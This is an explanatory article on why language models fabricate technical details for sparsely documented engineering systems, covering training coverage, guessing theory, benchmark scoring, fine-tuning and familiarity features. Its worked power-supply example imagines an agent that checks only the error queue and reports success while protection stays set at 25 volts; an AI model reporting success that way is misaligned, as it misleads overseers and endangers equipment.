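# Large language models on specialised engineering tasks outside their training coverage

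## Engineering tasks, training coverage and fabrication

A large language model is a computer program that generates text one piece at a time, based on the probability of each piece given the text before it. Engineers use these models to write control software, describe circuits, look up settings and interpret error messages. The answers tend to be good for popular programming languages and widely sold tools. For a system that few people have written about publicly, a model can give an equally fluent and detailed answer that includes a function, parameter or numerical limit that does not exist. Presenting such an invented technical detail as fact is called fabrication. It is one kind of hallucination, the field's broader term for any plausible but false statement by a model.

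### What a model takes from text

Developers build a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, an algorithm runs through a very large amount of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the model gives a higher probability to the word that actually came next. No one labels the sentences true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) concludes from this that mistakes in spelling and bracket matching disappear as models grow, because both follow consistent patterns, but that arbitrary facts that occur rarely cannot be predicted from patterns. It compares the problem to asking an image classifier for a pet's birthday from a photograph. Much engineering detail is similarly arbitrary. For example, neither physics nor the grammar of a command language determines whether a manufacturer called its command `ON` or `START`.

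In post-training, the next stage, developers show the model examples of good answers or reward the answers that graders prefer. This could in principle teach abstention, which means declining to answer or admitting ignorance. OpenAI says it only partly succeeds because most tests count just the right answers, so a guess sometimes earns a point and an abstention never does. A formal proof that some guessing follows from the training objective itself is consistent with this account. Counting just the right answers can hide large differences in error rates, as in OpenAI's figures for SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The older model's accuracy was two points higher, but about a quarter of the answers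 it gave were correct, against nearly half for the newer model.

To abstain at the right times, a model needs to be calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be right. OpenAI argues that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy and can be easier for a small model. A model with no knowledge of Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, whereas one with a little has to estimate whether it can answer correctly. Calibration is presumably also harder for equipment that closely resembles a familiar product than for entirely unfamiliar equipment.

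### Training coverage and its proxies

Training coverage is how much, and how consistently, a subject appeared in a model's training data. A common Python function appears in tutorials, forum answers, bug reports and many thousands of programs, and these mostly agree. A proprietary controller may have a single manual behind a customer login, with all its working code inside company networks, and little has been written yet about a new product. Coverage can also be plentiful but inconsistent, as when an old tool has several incompatible versions and much of the discussion contradicts how the current one works.

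Training can cover a technical standard well but cover a particular instrument that uses it poorly, as happened with SCPI (Standard Commands for Programmable Instruments). The IVI Foundation's *The SCPI Standard* describes SCPI as a common language between computers and test instruments, made up of plain text commands that a program in any language can send. In *From Text to Test* (2024), ChatGPT readily explained what SCPI is and how to use it with Keithley instruments. In *TMIQ*, Olowe and Chitnis (2025) wrote 101 questions about a single Keysight oscilloscope, each with one SCPI command as its answer. Models from 2024 showed only limited knowledge of the commands unaided, and did far better with the instrument's programming manual in the prompt.

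Only the developer of a closed model could measure its training coverage directly. Sharma and Chopra (2026) therefore used public substitutes in *EsoLang-Bench*. In May 2026 they counted GitHub repositories by topic tag and found 684,596 for Python, 2,028 for Brainfuck and 11 for Shakespeare, the last two being languages with deliberately exotic syntax. Tag counts are too low because owners choose which tags to apply, but no plausible undercount would account for a difference that large. Researchers can use such counts to look for a capability gap, meaning a type of task on which a model fails although it succeeds on comparable tasks in familiar settings.

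A finer proxy for training coverage is how often a particular interface, a call by which one program uses another, occurs in public code. In *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) searched The Stack v2, a large open collection of code, for interfaces to Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. They classed up to 10 occurrences as low frequency, 11 to 100 as medium and more than 100 as high. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o wrote a valid call for 93.66% of high-frequency interfaces and 38.58% of low-frequency ones. For StarCoder2-15B, the figures were 88.78% and 24.72%. The second result is the better test of the proxy because StarCoder2-15B was trained on The Stack v2, so the counts describe its actual training data.

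The crudest proxy for training coverage is a product's release date. A product released after a model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends, cannot have any coverage, although its predecessors may. Jain and colleagues show an example in which StarCoder2-15B produces a nonexistent call for a newly released Amazon interface.

Repository counts are a poor measure of training coverage for equipment documented in PDF manuals, and none of these proxies captures what a developer added in post-training. Sharma and Chopra can discount post-training in their own case because nobody has a commercial reason to train a model on the Shakespeare programming language. That reasoning does not apply to, say, a niche industrial controller with paying customers.

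### Four different failures

A wrong answer about a rarely discussed system can come about in several ways, and the remedy depends on which. (To say that a model "knows" a command is shorthand: its parameters make the right command a probable output.)

Missing knowledge is the simplest case. The model never learned the detail, or learned it too weakly to recall it, and more effort at answering time does not help. Olowe and Chitnis saw a similar pattern in their tests. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning brought no improvement and often lowered scores slightly, whereas providing the manual helped a great deal. The lower scores may partly reflect the scoring method, since the longer answers were also harder for the scoring program to read.

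Faulty reasoning from correct knowledge is a different problem. A model may state correctly that the power a resistor dissipates is the voltage squared divided by the resistance, and then give 1.44 watts for 12 volts across 10 ohms, when the answer is 14.4. A manual would not have prevented this error, but any reader can find it by redoing the calculation.

A slip is an error that another attempt would avoid. Models usually choose their words by random sampling, weighted by probability, so the same question can get a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. Evaluators therefore report pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is. Even when a model always takes the most probable word, its answer can be a misleading guide to the knowledge it encodes. According to *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), the correct answer may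 be among the model's improbable outputs, and post-training by reward can make it more probable without adding new knowledge. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates facts that a model never encoded from facts that it encoded but fails to recall, and reports that the strongest models encode over 95% of the facts in its benchmark.

It is doubtful how far that figure applies to engineering equipment. A command printed in a single manual could easily belong to the other 5%, or fall outside what such a benchmark samples. Even if a model can produce the right command, one correct answer in two hundred attempts is of little use in practice without a verifier to pick it out. A verifier is anything that decides whether to accept an output, such as a compiler, a test suite, a simulator, another model or a person.

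In *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) count code as fabricated if it uses a library, function or parameter that does not exist, or a data type that contradicts the library's own definition. They exclude syntax errors, which they liken to grammatical mistakes. By this definition, between 8.1% and 40% of responses from models such as GPT-4 and Qwen3 8B contained fabrications on tasks that required libraries.

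Of the four failures, confidence makes only fabrication worse, because confidence is part of its definition. "Probably `OUTP ON`, by analogy with other supplies; check the manual" and "Send `OUTP ON`" contain the same guess, but the first is a reasonable hypothesis, while the second gives the reader no reason to check. A firm tone doesn't change whether a fact is missing or make a slip more likely to recur on the next attempt. It may well lend bad arithmetic undeserved trust, but readers can still check the working on the page. An invented command has no working to check, so only an outside source can expose it, and the tone of the answer affects whether readers consult one.

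### An invented example: the almost-standard power supply

This example uses a fictional 30-volt bench power supply whose commands follow SCPI with two exceptions. The command to switch the output on is `OUTP:START` instead of the usual `OUTP ON`. The over-voltage protection, which cuts the output if the voltage climbs too high, is specified as a margin of 0 to 20 volts above the set voltage, whereas other supplies use the trip voltage itself.

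Such a hybrid is realistic. Magna-Power's *SCPI Command Set*, the manual for a line of real power supplies, also has `OUTP:START` and `OUTP:STOP`. The SCPI Consortium's *Standard Commands for Programmable Instruments (SCPI)* (1999) aims to have instruments from different manufacturers use the same commands for the same functions, but it disclaims full interchangeability and allows manufacturers to add their own commands. It also requires a conforming instrument's manual to list these added commands separately.

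An engineer might ask a model for the commands to set a power supply to 12 volts, with overvoltage protection that trips at 13 volts, for a circuit board that 15 volts would destroy.

A recalled answer is `VOLT 12`, `VOLT:PROT 1`, `OUTP:START`. It is right, and the model produced it closed-book, that is, without search, documents or tools. This requires that the manual, or code written from it, appeared in the training data often enough. Nothing in the wording sets the answer apart from a lucky guess. (Test conditions are often less clear-cut than the term suggests: Sharma and Chopra switched off web access but put each language's documentation in the prompt.)

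A model that guesses the commands for this instrument borrows them from similar ones and answers with `VOLT 12`, `VOLT:PROT 13` and `OUTP ON`. Each is a real command on thousands of other instruments, but two of the three are fabrications when presented as commands for this one.

An abstaining answer might include `VOLT 12`, which hardly varies between power supplies, and a note to check the output and protection commands in the manual for that power supply model, which takes the engineer a few minutes.

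In a documentation-reading answer, the model works from the manual, which either the engineer pastes in or the model retrieves as an agent, running in a loop with tools such as a file editor, a shell or the instrument itself. In *Toward Full Autonomous Laboratory Instrumentation Control with Large Language Models* (2026), researchers handled a non-standard interface by putting the manufacturer's documentation into ChatGPT's prompts and refining the code using feedback from the system. Results depend heavily on what the manual excerpt contains. When Jain and colleagues gave the small model StarCoder2-3B the right entry for each interface, a description in words raised the share of valid calls from 41.80% to 53.22%, while a list of the required and optional arguments raised it to 86.82%. A page from the wrong manual can override correct information the model learned in training.

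If the engineer sends the guessed commands, the supply responds as follows.

| Command | On a usual SCPI supply | On the invented supply | Error on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| `VOLT 12` | Sets 12 V | Sets 12 V | None |
| `VOLT:PROT 13` | Trips at 13 V | Trips at 25 V (12 + 13) | None |
| `OUTP ON` | Output on | Output stays off | -113, "Undefined header" |

Error code -113 means that a command is syntactically correct but not defined for the device, according to an instrument manual on ManualsOnline. The instrument stores errors in a queue and does not report them automatically. Under both the standard and Kikusui's *Regurated DC Power Supply PWX series* manual, a program has to send `SYST:ERR?` to read the oldest error. If the software never sends this query, the output stays off and the software receives no error message.

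The protection error leaves no record, because 13 is a legal value. Reading the setting back with `VOLT:PROT?` returns 13, which looks like confirmation. A larger number could have exposed the misunderstanding. An engineer who wanted a trip at 28 volts would have exceeded the 20-volt margin and received error -222, "Data out of range". The SCPI Consortium also defines an optional query, `SYST:HELP:HEAD?`, that returns a list of every command an instrument accepts. On the invented supply, that list would reveal `OUTP:START`. It would also include `VOLT:PROT`, but it would not show that the number has an unusual meaning.

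An agent that checked its work only against the error queue would do worse here than a person who gave up at the first error message. The agent would read -113, try `OUTP:START`, find the queue empty and report success. But the original mistake had kept the output off, so correcting it would leave the board running with its protection set at 25 volts.

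## The statistical theory of why models guess

Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech proved that pretraining leads to guessing in a preprint that OpenAI published in September 2025. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) revised it for *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They argue that pretraining makes a model guess at details it had no way to learn, and that most of the tests developers use afterwards reward guessing.

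### From producing statements to judging them

Producing only valid statements is harder than judging whether a given statement is valid, because it implicitly means judging every candidate. To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues take a finite collection of plausible statements, of which V are valid and E are errors, and set up a judging test. Half of the test items are valid statements, in the proportions in which they occur in the kind of text the model learns from. The other half are errors picked at random. A language model can take this test without extra training because it already assigns a probability to every statement. It accepts a statement whose probability is above 1/E and rejects the rest. The two error rates are related as follows:

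generation error ≥ 2 × judging error − V/E − δ

Generation error is the probability that the model produces an error, judging error is the share of test items it mislabels, and δ (delta) measures miscalibration.

Suppose a register, a numbered location through which software controls a chip, could have any of 256 addresses, and a model with no information about which is right gives each a probability of 1/256. There is one valid statement and 255 errors, so the cut-off is 1/255. Every address falls below it, so the model rejects them all, including the correct one. The correct statement makes up half of the test, so the judging error is one half. With δ at zero, the formula gives a generation error of at least 1 − 1/255, or 99.6%. This agrees with the actual error rate of a model picking evenly among 256 addresses, which is also 99.6%.

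The factor of two follows from considering the two ways to mislabel an item. If the model accepts an error, that error makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/E, which is more than twice as much. If the model rejects valid statements, these make up some share of real text, and a calibrated model's low-probability statements together make up the same share of its output. The valid statements among them can account for at most V/E of the model's output, because each has a probability of at most 1/E, and errors make up the rest of that share.

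Calibration here is measured by δ, the difference between the share of the model's output that consists of statements above the cut-off and the share of real text that does. It does not measure whether stated confidence matches accuracy. Pretraining should make δ small. If a model gave those statements too much or too little probability overall, scaling their probabilities by a constant would improve its predictions, so δ is zero for a model at the optimum. OpenAI reprints charts for GPT-4 in which the pretrained model is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and the model after reinforcement learning is less so.

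The theorem allows for a model that never errs because it answers "I don't know" to everything. If real text always gives the register's address, such a model always outputs a sentence that the text never contains. This makes δ equal to 1, so the formula no longer guarantees any errors.

The theorem also assumes that the training text is free of errors; mistakes in real text would probably raise the error rate further. The bound is only useful if wrong answers far outnumber right ones. A question about whether a pin is active at high or low voltage has one right answer and one wrong answer, so V/E is 1 and the bound gives no information. A separate theorem covers multiple-choice questions of this kind.

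### Facts that appear once

The theory's best-known consequence is about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) contains an earlier version of this result, without prompts or the option to abstain. In the newer version, each question has one correct answer, picked at random and independently of the others, so knowing one answer doesn't help with another. The singleton rate is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the total number of training examples. A pretrained model's error rate should be roughly at least that high. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear many times, so their singleton rate is zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

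The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. If many items in a sample turned up only once, further sampling would probably turn up many new ones. The share of facts seen only once therefore indicates how much the training data left out. In the proof, an ideal learner memorises every answer it has seen, including those it saw once, and errs only on questions it never saw, so the facts seen once need not be the ones a model gets wrong.

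A fictional motor controller has little public documentation, and the training data contain 1,000 statements of its register addresses. Fifty registers account for 700 of these statements, and another 300 registers appear once each. The singleton rate is therefore 300/1,000, or 30%. If people ask about the registers in the same proportions as they write about them, a pretrained model would be expected to give a wrong address about 30% of the time, mainly for registers that are in the manual but not in the training data.

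That 30% is an estimate and not a guarantee. The full bound, which holds with 99% probability for N training examples, is:

generation error ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With 1,000 examples, the third term is about 2.4, so the bound is negative and uninformative for the controller on its own. If a million such statements about a thousand similar controllers had the same singleton rate, and each question had 255 wrong answers, the bound would be 0.300 − 0.008 − 0.118, or about 17%, minus δ. Turing's estimate is still accurate on average for small samples if the statements are drawn independently.

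Engineering documents often violate that condition. If ten websites copy one manual, every register in it appears ten times and the singleton rate is zero, although there is only one source. A low singleton rate also doesn't guarantee correct answers. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that book and article references usually appear in several places, yet models are notorious for inventing them. They suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. The same may be true of long tables of register addresses.

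The 30% figure is also an average over all questions, but engineers are more likely to ask a model about obscure registers than about the fifty that everyone discusses. For a register that never appeared in the training data, a model that guesses uniformly among 256 addresses is almost always wrong.

*Innovation* (2026) criticises the 2023 version of the bound for becoming uninformative once the training data are large enough relative to the number of unseen statements, unless an assumption is added about how probability is spread over those statements. The newer theorem avoids this problem because its correction term shrinks as the data grow, but it must assume that answers are entirely random.

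### How scoring rewards guessing

Right-or-wrong scoring favours guessing over abstaining on details like these. An abstention earns nothing, while a guess with a 40% chance of being correct earns 0.4 points on average. Guessing has the higher expected score whenever the guess has any chance of being correct, which OpenAI calls trivial to prove.

The proposed remedy is to deduct points for errors and to state the deduction in the question. The test sets a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t). An answer with probability c of being correct then earns c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is positive only if c is greater than t. At a threshold of 75% an error costs 3 points, so the 40% guess earns 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4. (The preprint gives the penalty at this threshold as 2, which is a misprint. The *Nature* version has 3.)

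| Threshold t | Cost of an error | Average score at 40% confidence | Average score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

Deducting marks for wrong answers is an old idea, used in exams such as India's JEE engineering entrance exam and, in earlier years, the American SAT. Telling the model the penalty is newer, and Kalai and colleagues call this an open rubric. A few benchmarks already penalise wrong answers, but a model that isn't told the penalty cannot adjust to it.

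OpenAI reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. One of the nine was SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 software problems from GitHub, where a patch either passes the tests or fails. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its grading instructions, "I don't know" could score 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing fabrications could score 5 or 6.

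Kalai and colleagues tested open rubrics on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA with four models from 2025. They also tried a method to reduce fabrication, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the method lowered every model's accuracy, for example from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 42% for GPT-5. When the question stated a penalty of one point per error, the same method raised every model's score: Gemini 3 Pro went from 0.46 to 0.55, GPT-5 from 0.18 to 0.30, Grok 4 from 0.22 to 0.26 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.17. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the method, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

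The experiment shows that the scoring rule can change which method looks better. It doesn't show how much such scores influence what developers release, and this part of the argument is weaker. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini was slightly less accurate than the older o4-mini, but the company released it anyway. The clearest use of open rubrics on a benchmark is still the researchers' own. They concede that ordinary users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model that behaves well when told the penalty for errors might still guess when it isn't told.

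A single confidence threshold per question is also too coarse for engineering work. The framework counts an answer as an error if it contains any falsehood. An answer with ten independent details, each 90% likely to be correct, is entirely correct only 35% of the time. At a threshold of 75%, the model should withhold the whole answer, although each detail would meet the threshold on its own. An engineer would usually prefer to see all ten details with the doubtful ones marked.

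The right penalty also depends on whether anything will catch the mistake. In the power supply example, the wrong output command wastes a minute or two as long as someone reads the error queue, while the wrong protection setting goes unnoticed and could destroy the board. A sensible grader would penalise the second mistake far more heavily, even though both came in the same answer. For the same reason, right-or-wrong scoring is less harmful where a compiler or test suite checks every attempt.

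### Arbitrary details and derivable behaviour

Register addresses, part numbers and command names are close to the arbitrary facts in the theorem, but few are completely random. Manufacturers often space registers evenly and encode the package or temperature range in a part number. A model that has learned such a pattern can answer correctly about a part it never saw, so its error rate may be lower than the singleton rate. The same model can do worse than random guessing on a product that breaks the pattern. For example, a model that has learned SCPI from thousands of ordinary power supplies will pick `OUTP ON` for the fictional one nearly every time.

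The singleton rate doesn't apply to behaviour that follows from principles. A model can work out the power from 12 volts across 10 ohms without having seen that example, because the rule appears in many texts. The general inequality still holds, so a model that cannot tell valid answers from invalid ones will produce invalid ones. But the cause is then more likely to be a poor model than missing data. OpenAI's example is counting the letter D in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, spelled out the word and reliably counted one. Reasoning could fix this error because the question contained everything needed to answer it. Reasoning did not help with the oscilloscope commands that Olowe and Chitnis tested, because the models lacked a fact they needed.

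Some answers are fully determined but infeasible to compute. A model asked to decrypt a message without the key will almost always be wrong if it answers, however good its training.

Many engineering questions require both derivation and arbitrary facts. In the power supply example, a model can work out that 13 volts is a sensible trip voltage, but not that the manufacturer chose to specify it as a margin. The theory cannot predict how often such mixed answers fail, because one wrong convention can make an answer wrong even when the rest of the reasoning is correct.

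### Whether fabrication is inevitable

Older work appears to show that no model can be free of hallucination. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) defines an imaginary world in which a computable function gives each question exactly one correct answer. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one question wrong.

The proof uses diagonalisation, a technique Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Every model at every stage of training goes in one list, and every possible question goes in another. The correct answer to the first question is defined as something other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second as something other than the second model's, and so on, so every model is wrong at least once. If the correct answer to each question instead differs from the answers of all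 models up to that point in the list, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

The proof is sound, but it has little bearing on the motor controller. It defines the correct answers specifically to contradict the models, whereas a real register map is a finite table that a computer can store and repeat without error. Being wrong on infinitely many questions also doesn't mean being wrong often. A model that failed only on questions longer than a billion characters would meet the definition, but its failures wouldn't affect engineering work. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, likewise reject this kind of inevitability as an explanation for the problems people see in practice. They also mention a version based on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop, which no algorithm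 can answer correctly for every program. This example is less contrived because engineers do ask that question about control software, but it rests on essentially the same argument.

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from the theorem that models need outside help, such as document retrieval and human intervention. The advice is good, but the theorem is a weak reason for it, because a model combined with a fixed database is also a computable function and the same proof applies.

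OpenAI replies to such claims that only base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining, must hallucinate. Its counterexample is a program that answers what it can from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know". OpenAI also accepts that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer. The two sides mostly disagree about definitions. Xu and colleagues allow only one correct output per question, so an abstention counts as a hallucination unless it happens to be that output, whereas Kalai and colleagues always count an abstention as valid. Each theorem is correct under its own definition, but Kalai and colleagues' is more useful to someone about to power up a circuit board, because an answer such as "check the manual" does no damage.

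However, a model that abstains to avoid errors also loses valid output. According to *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024), for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. The database program avoids errors by giving up nearly all of that range. It can also easily decide when to abstain by checking whether a question is in its database. A language model has no such list, so it has to estimate its chance of being right.

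Even with a perfect estimate, a model would fabricate some answers. Suppose that 95% of power supplies accept `OUTP ON` and that a model, asked about one it has never seen, is therefore 95% confident. If its threshold for answering is 90%, it will answer, and it will be right about 95% of supplies and wrong about the rest, including the fictional one. Raising the threshold above 95% would prevent those errors, but the model would then withhold the correct command from users of the other supplies. To do better, it would need some sign that a particular supply is unusual, either in the question or in its own internal signals of familiarity.

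## Experiments on training and on the model's internal signals

Language models have internal signals that track how familiar a name is, and researchers can change a model's answers by altering those signals. They have also altered training data and rewards, then measured the effect on invented answers. Most of these experiments use questions about people, places, films and songs, because public databases supply thousands of correct answers for automatic grading. Apart from some coding tests by OpenAI, none involves a technical system, so applying their findings to engineering equipment is an inference.

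### How many documents a fact needs

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) searched language models' training data for documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of the questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and over 55% when there were around 10,000, a gain of roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase. The counts are noisy, since in a sample of 300 of these documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

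People who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts aren't inherently harder. To test the cause directly, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large web crawl, then trained it again without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents and barely changed on questions with few, where it was already poor. The deletions removed about 30% of the crawl, so the second model also had less text overall, and a run with a random 30% removed would have been a useful control. However, they report that even five times more data usually brings only small gains, so the smaller crawl probably doesn't explain the sharp drop.

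The number of documents that mention the subject predicts accuracy less well than the number that mention both the subject and the answer. Among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents about the subject no longer predicted accuracy. Counts of repositories or web pages that name a product have the same weakness, because a power supply may be widely discussed even though hardly any public text gives its output command.

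*Head-to-Tail* (2023) reports that GPT-4 and Llama 2-70B were less accurate on rare subjects than on popular ones, but that their accuracy differed little between common and rare kinds of fact. If this carried over to engineering, a model would handle an unusual setting on a famous product better than an ordinary setting on an obscure one. Jain and colleagues' tests suggest that fame doesn't help much, since GPT-4o usually failed on rare interfaces to Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, which are famous. Their result is also the closest technical counterpart to the document counts, although it shows correlation, not causation.

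For questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from this trend and estimated that a model would need over 10¹⁸ parameters, more than five million times as many as BLOOM, to match people on these questions. The estimate assumed the training methods of 2022. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* reports that the strongest recent models encode over 95% of the facts in a benchmark, and if that is right, the estimate has proved inaccurate.

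Their results on other remedies have held up better. Pooling more web data is unlikely to help much, because a fact that is rare in one large collection is usually rare in the others. Across five collections, the rank correlations between document counts were 0.87 to 0.97. Putting the right Wikipedia paragraph in the prompt helped most on the rarest facts, much as the programming manual helped with oscilloscope commands.

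### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

A company whose products have little training coverage might try fine-tuning, which means continuing a model's training on a smaller set of examples, such as the company's support answers. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested how new facts in the fine-tuning data affect a model. They used Google's PaLM 2-S and questions about people, places and organisations. For each question, they collected 170 answers from the model before fine-tuning and classed the fact as unknown if every answer was wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets with different shares of unknown facts. The standard test gave no credit for abstaining, so they used lower accuracy as a sign of more invented answers.

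The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on separate questions peaked after five to ten passes through the examples, when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones, and the unknown ones had done little harm. After 50 passes it had learned all the facts, and its accuracy on other questions had dropped. The drop was largest when every example was unknown. Of the test questions the model had answered reliably before fine-tuning, it still got 95.6% right when training stopped at the peak, but only 55.8% after 50 passes.

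A simple formula fits the results fairly well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the shares of the fine-tuning set made up of known and unknown facts that the model has learned. If half the set is known and half unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6%, and one that has learned both halves should score about 36.4%. The measured scores were somewhat higher but fell by the same 4.2 points, from 43.0% to 38.8%.

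The damage also spread to kinds of question that were not in the fine-tuning set. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming a company's founder. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model probably learns a general habit of giving answers it has no basis for. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites later work that found, more specifically, that the newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. Because of this second effect, a model that an equipment maker fine-tuned on one product's commands might start offering them for other products.

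Stopping fine-tuning early or filtering out the unknown facts avoids most of the harm. Llama 3's developers matched their fine-tuning examples to what the model already knew. Another option is to keep the unknown questions and replace their answers with "I don't know". The table shows the outcomes per 100 test questions, calculated from the accuracy and answer rates that Gekhman and colleagues report for a fine-tuning set in which half the facts were unknown to the model.

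| Answer given for unknown facts | Passes | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 5–10 | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| The true answer | 50 | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 5–10 | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| "I don't know" | 50 | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

At the early stopping point, relabelling removed about 35 wrong answers at a cost of about 7 correct ones.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why relabelling works. Pretraining leaves a model with few associations that help it learn the answer to an unfamiliar question, but the model can still reduce its training error by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. It then gives that kind of answer to other unfamiliar questions.

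In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions. In the first set, the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second, half were B and half were C. Both resulting models did well on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model spread its guesses evenly across the four letters, while the second increasingly chose B or C, even when the correct answer was A or D.

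A model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar trivia questions abstained more often as the test questions became less familiar. A model trained with the same number of "I don't know" labels, assigned without regard to familiarity, abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. Abstention examples therefore have to match the gaps in a particular model's knowledge, and a set made for one model may work poorly for another.

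This would explain why fabricated technical answers look so exact. If every support answer in a fine-tuning set contains a precise command, a model should learn to give precise commands even for products its training data doesn't cover. Kang and colleagues show the effect for multiple-choice exam answers and trivia, so it remains a prediction for commands.

### How a familiar name can switch off a refusal

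For any of this to work, a model needs some signal that distinguishes familiar questions from unfamiliar ones. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such a signal in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B. A model represents each piece of text internally as a long list of numbers. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites this list as a combination of a few features from a large catalogue, and looked for features that were active almost only on known names or almost only on unknown ones. They counted a basketball player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two details about it right, and as unknown if it got every detail wrong.

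One feature in Gemma 2 2B was active on the known names "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on the unknown names "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". To test whether these features affect behaviour, the researchers increased them while the chat version of the model was answering. Increasing the unknown-name feature made the model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Increasing the known-name feature made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player about whom it had previously declined to answer.

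These interventions are strong, about twice the size of the model's normal internal signal at that point. Even so, increasing the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly across the 100 questions, and the effects were weaker in the two larger models. Removing the unknown-name feature from Gemma 2 2B sharply reduced refusals, which is better evidence that the model ordinarily relies on that feature.

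Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the pretrained model, before its developers had taught it to decline questions. Post-training seems to have connected refusal to an existing familiarity signal. This fits what Kang and colleagues observed, since a model with such a signal could easily learn to give one kind of answer to unfamiliar questions and another to familiar ones.

The same unknown-name feature that affects whether the model answers also interferes with its recall. When the model answers a question about a known person, parts of it called attention heads copy stored details from the name to the place where the answer begins. When the researchers increased the unknown-name feature, these heads attended less to the name.

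In 2025, Anthropic described a similar mechanism in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. An internal "I don't know" signal makes the model refuse to answer by default, unless features for known entities switch the signal off. Anthropic hypothesises that many hallucinations happen when these features switch it off by mistake.

If the same mechanism applies to questions about equipment, it could lead the model to give a wrong command for the fictional power supply. An engineer's question names a well-known manufacturer and mentions SCPI. Both are common in the training data, so features for known entities become active and suppress the signal to decline. The model has no stored detail about this particular supply, so it answers with the usual `OUTP ON`. It recognised the manufacturer and the command language correctly, but neither determines which command switches on this supply's output.

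Neither study traced these steps for a piece of equipment. The four categories that Ferrando and colleagues measured contain no technical systems, and Anthropic's examples are about people. Ferrando and colleagues also discarded every entity that fell between known and unknown, to get a clean comparison. The almost-standard power supply belongs in that middle group, because a model would get `VOLT 12` right and the output command wrong. The "Michael Joordan" example suggests that a model might recognise a small change in a part number as unfamiliar, but valid part numbers often differ by a single character.

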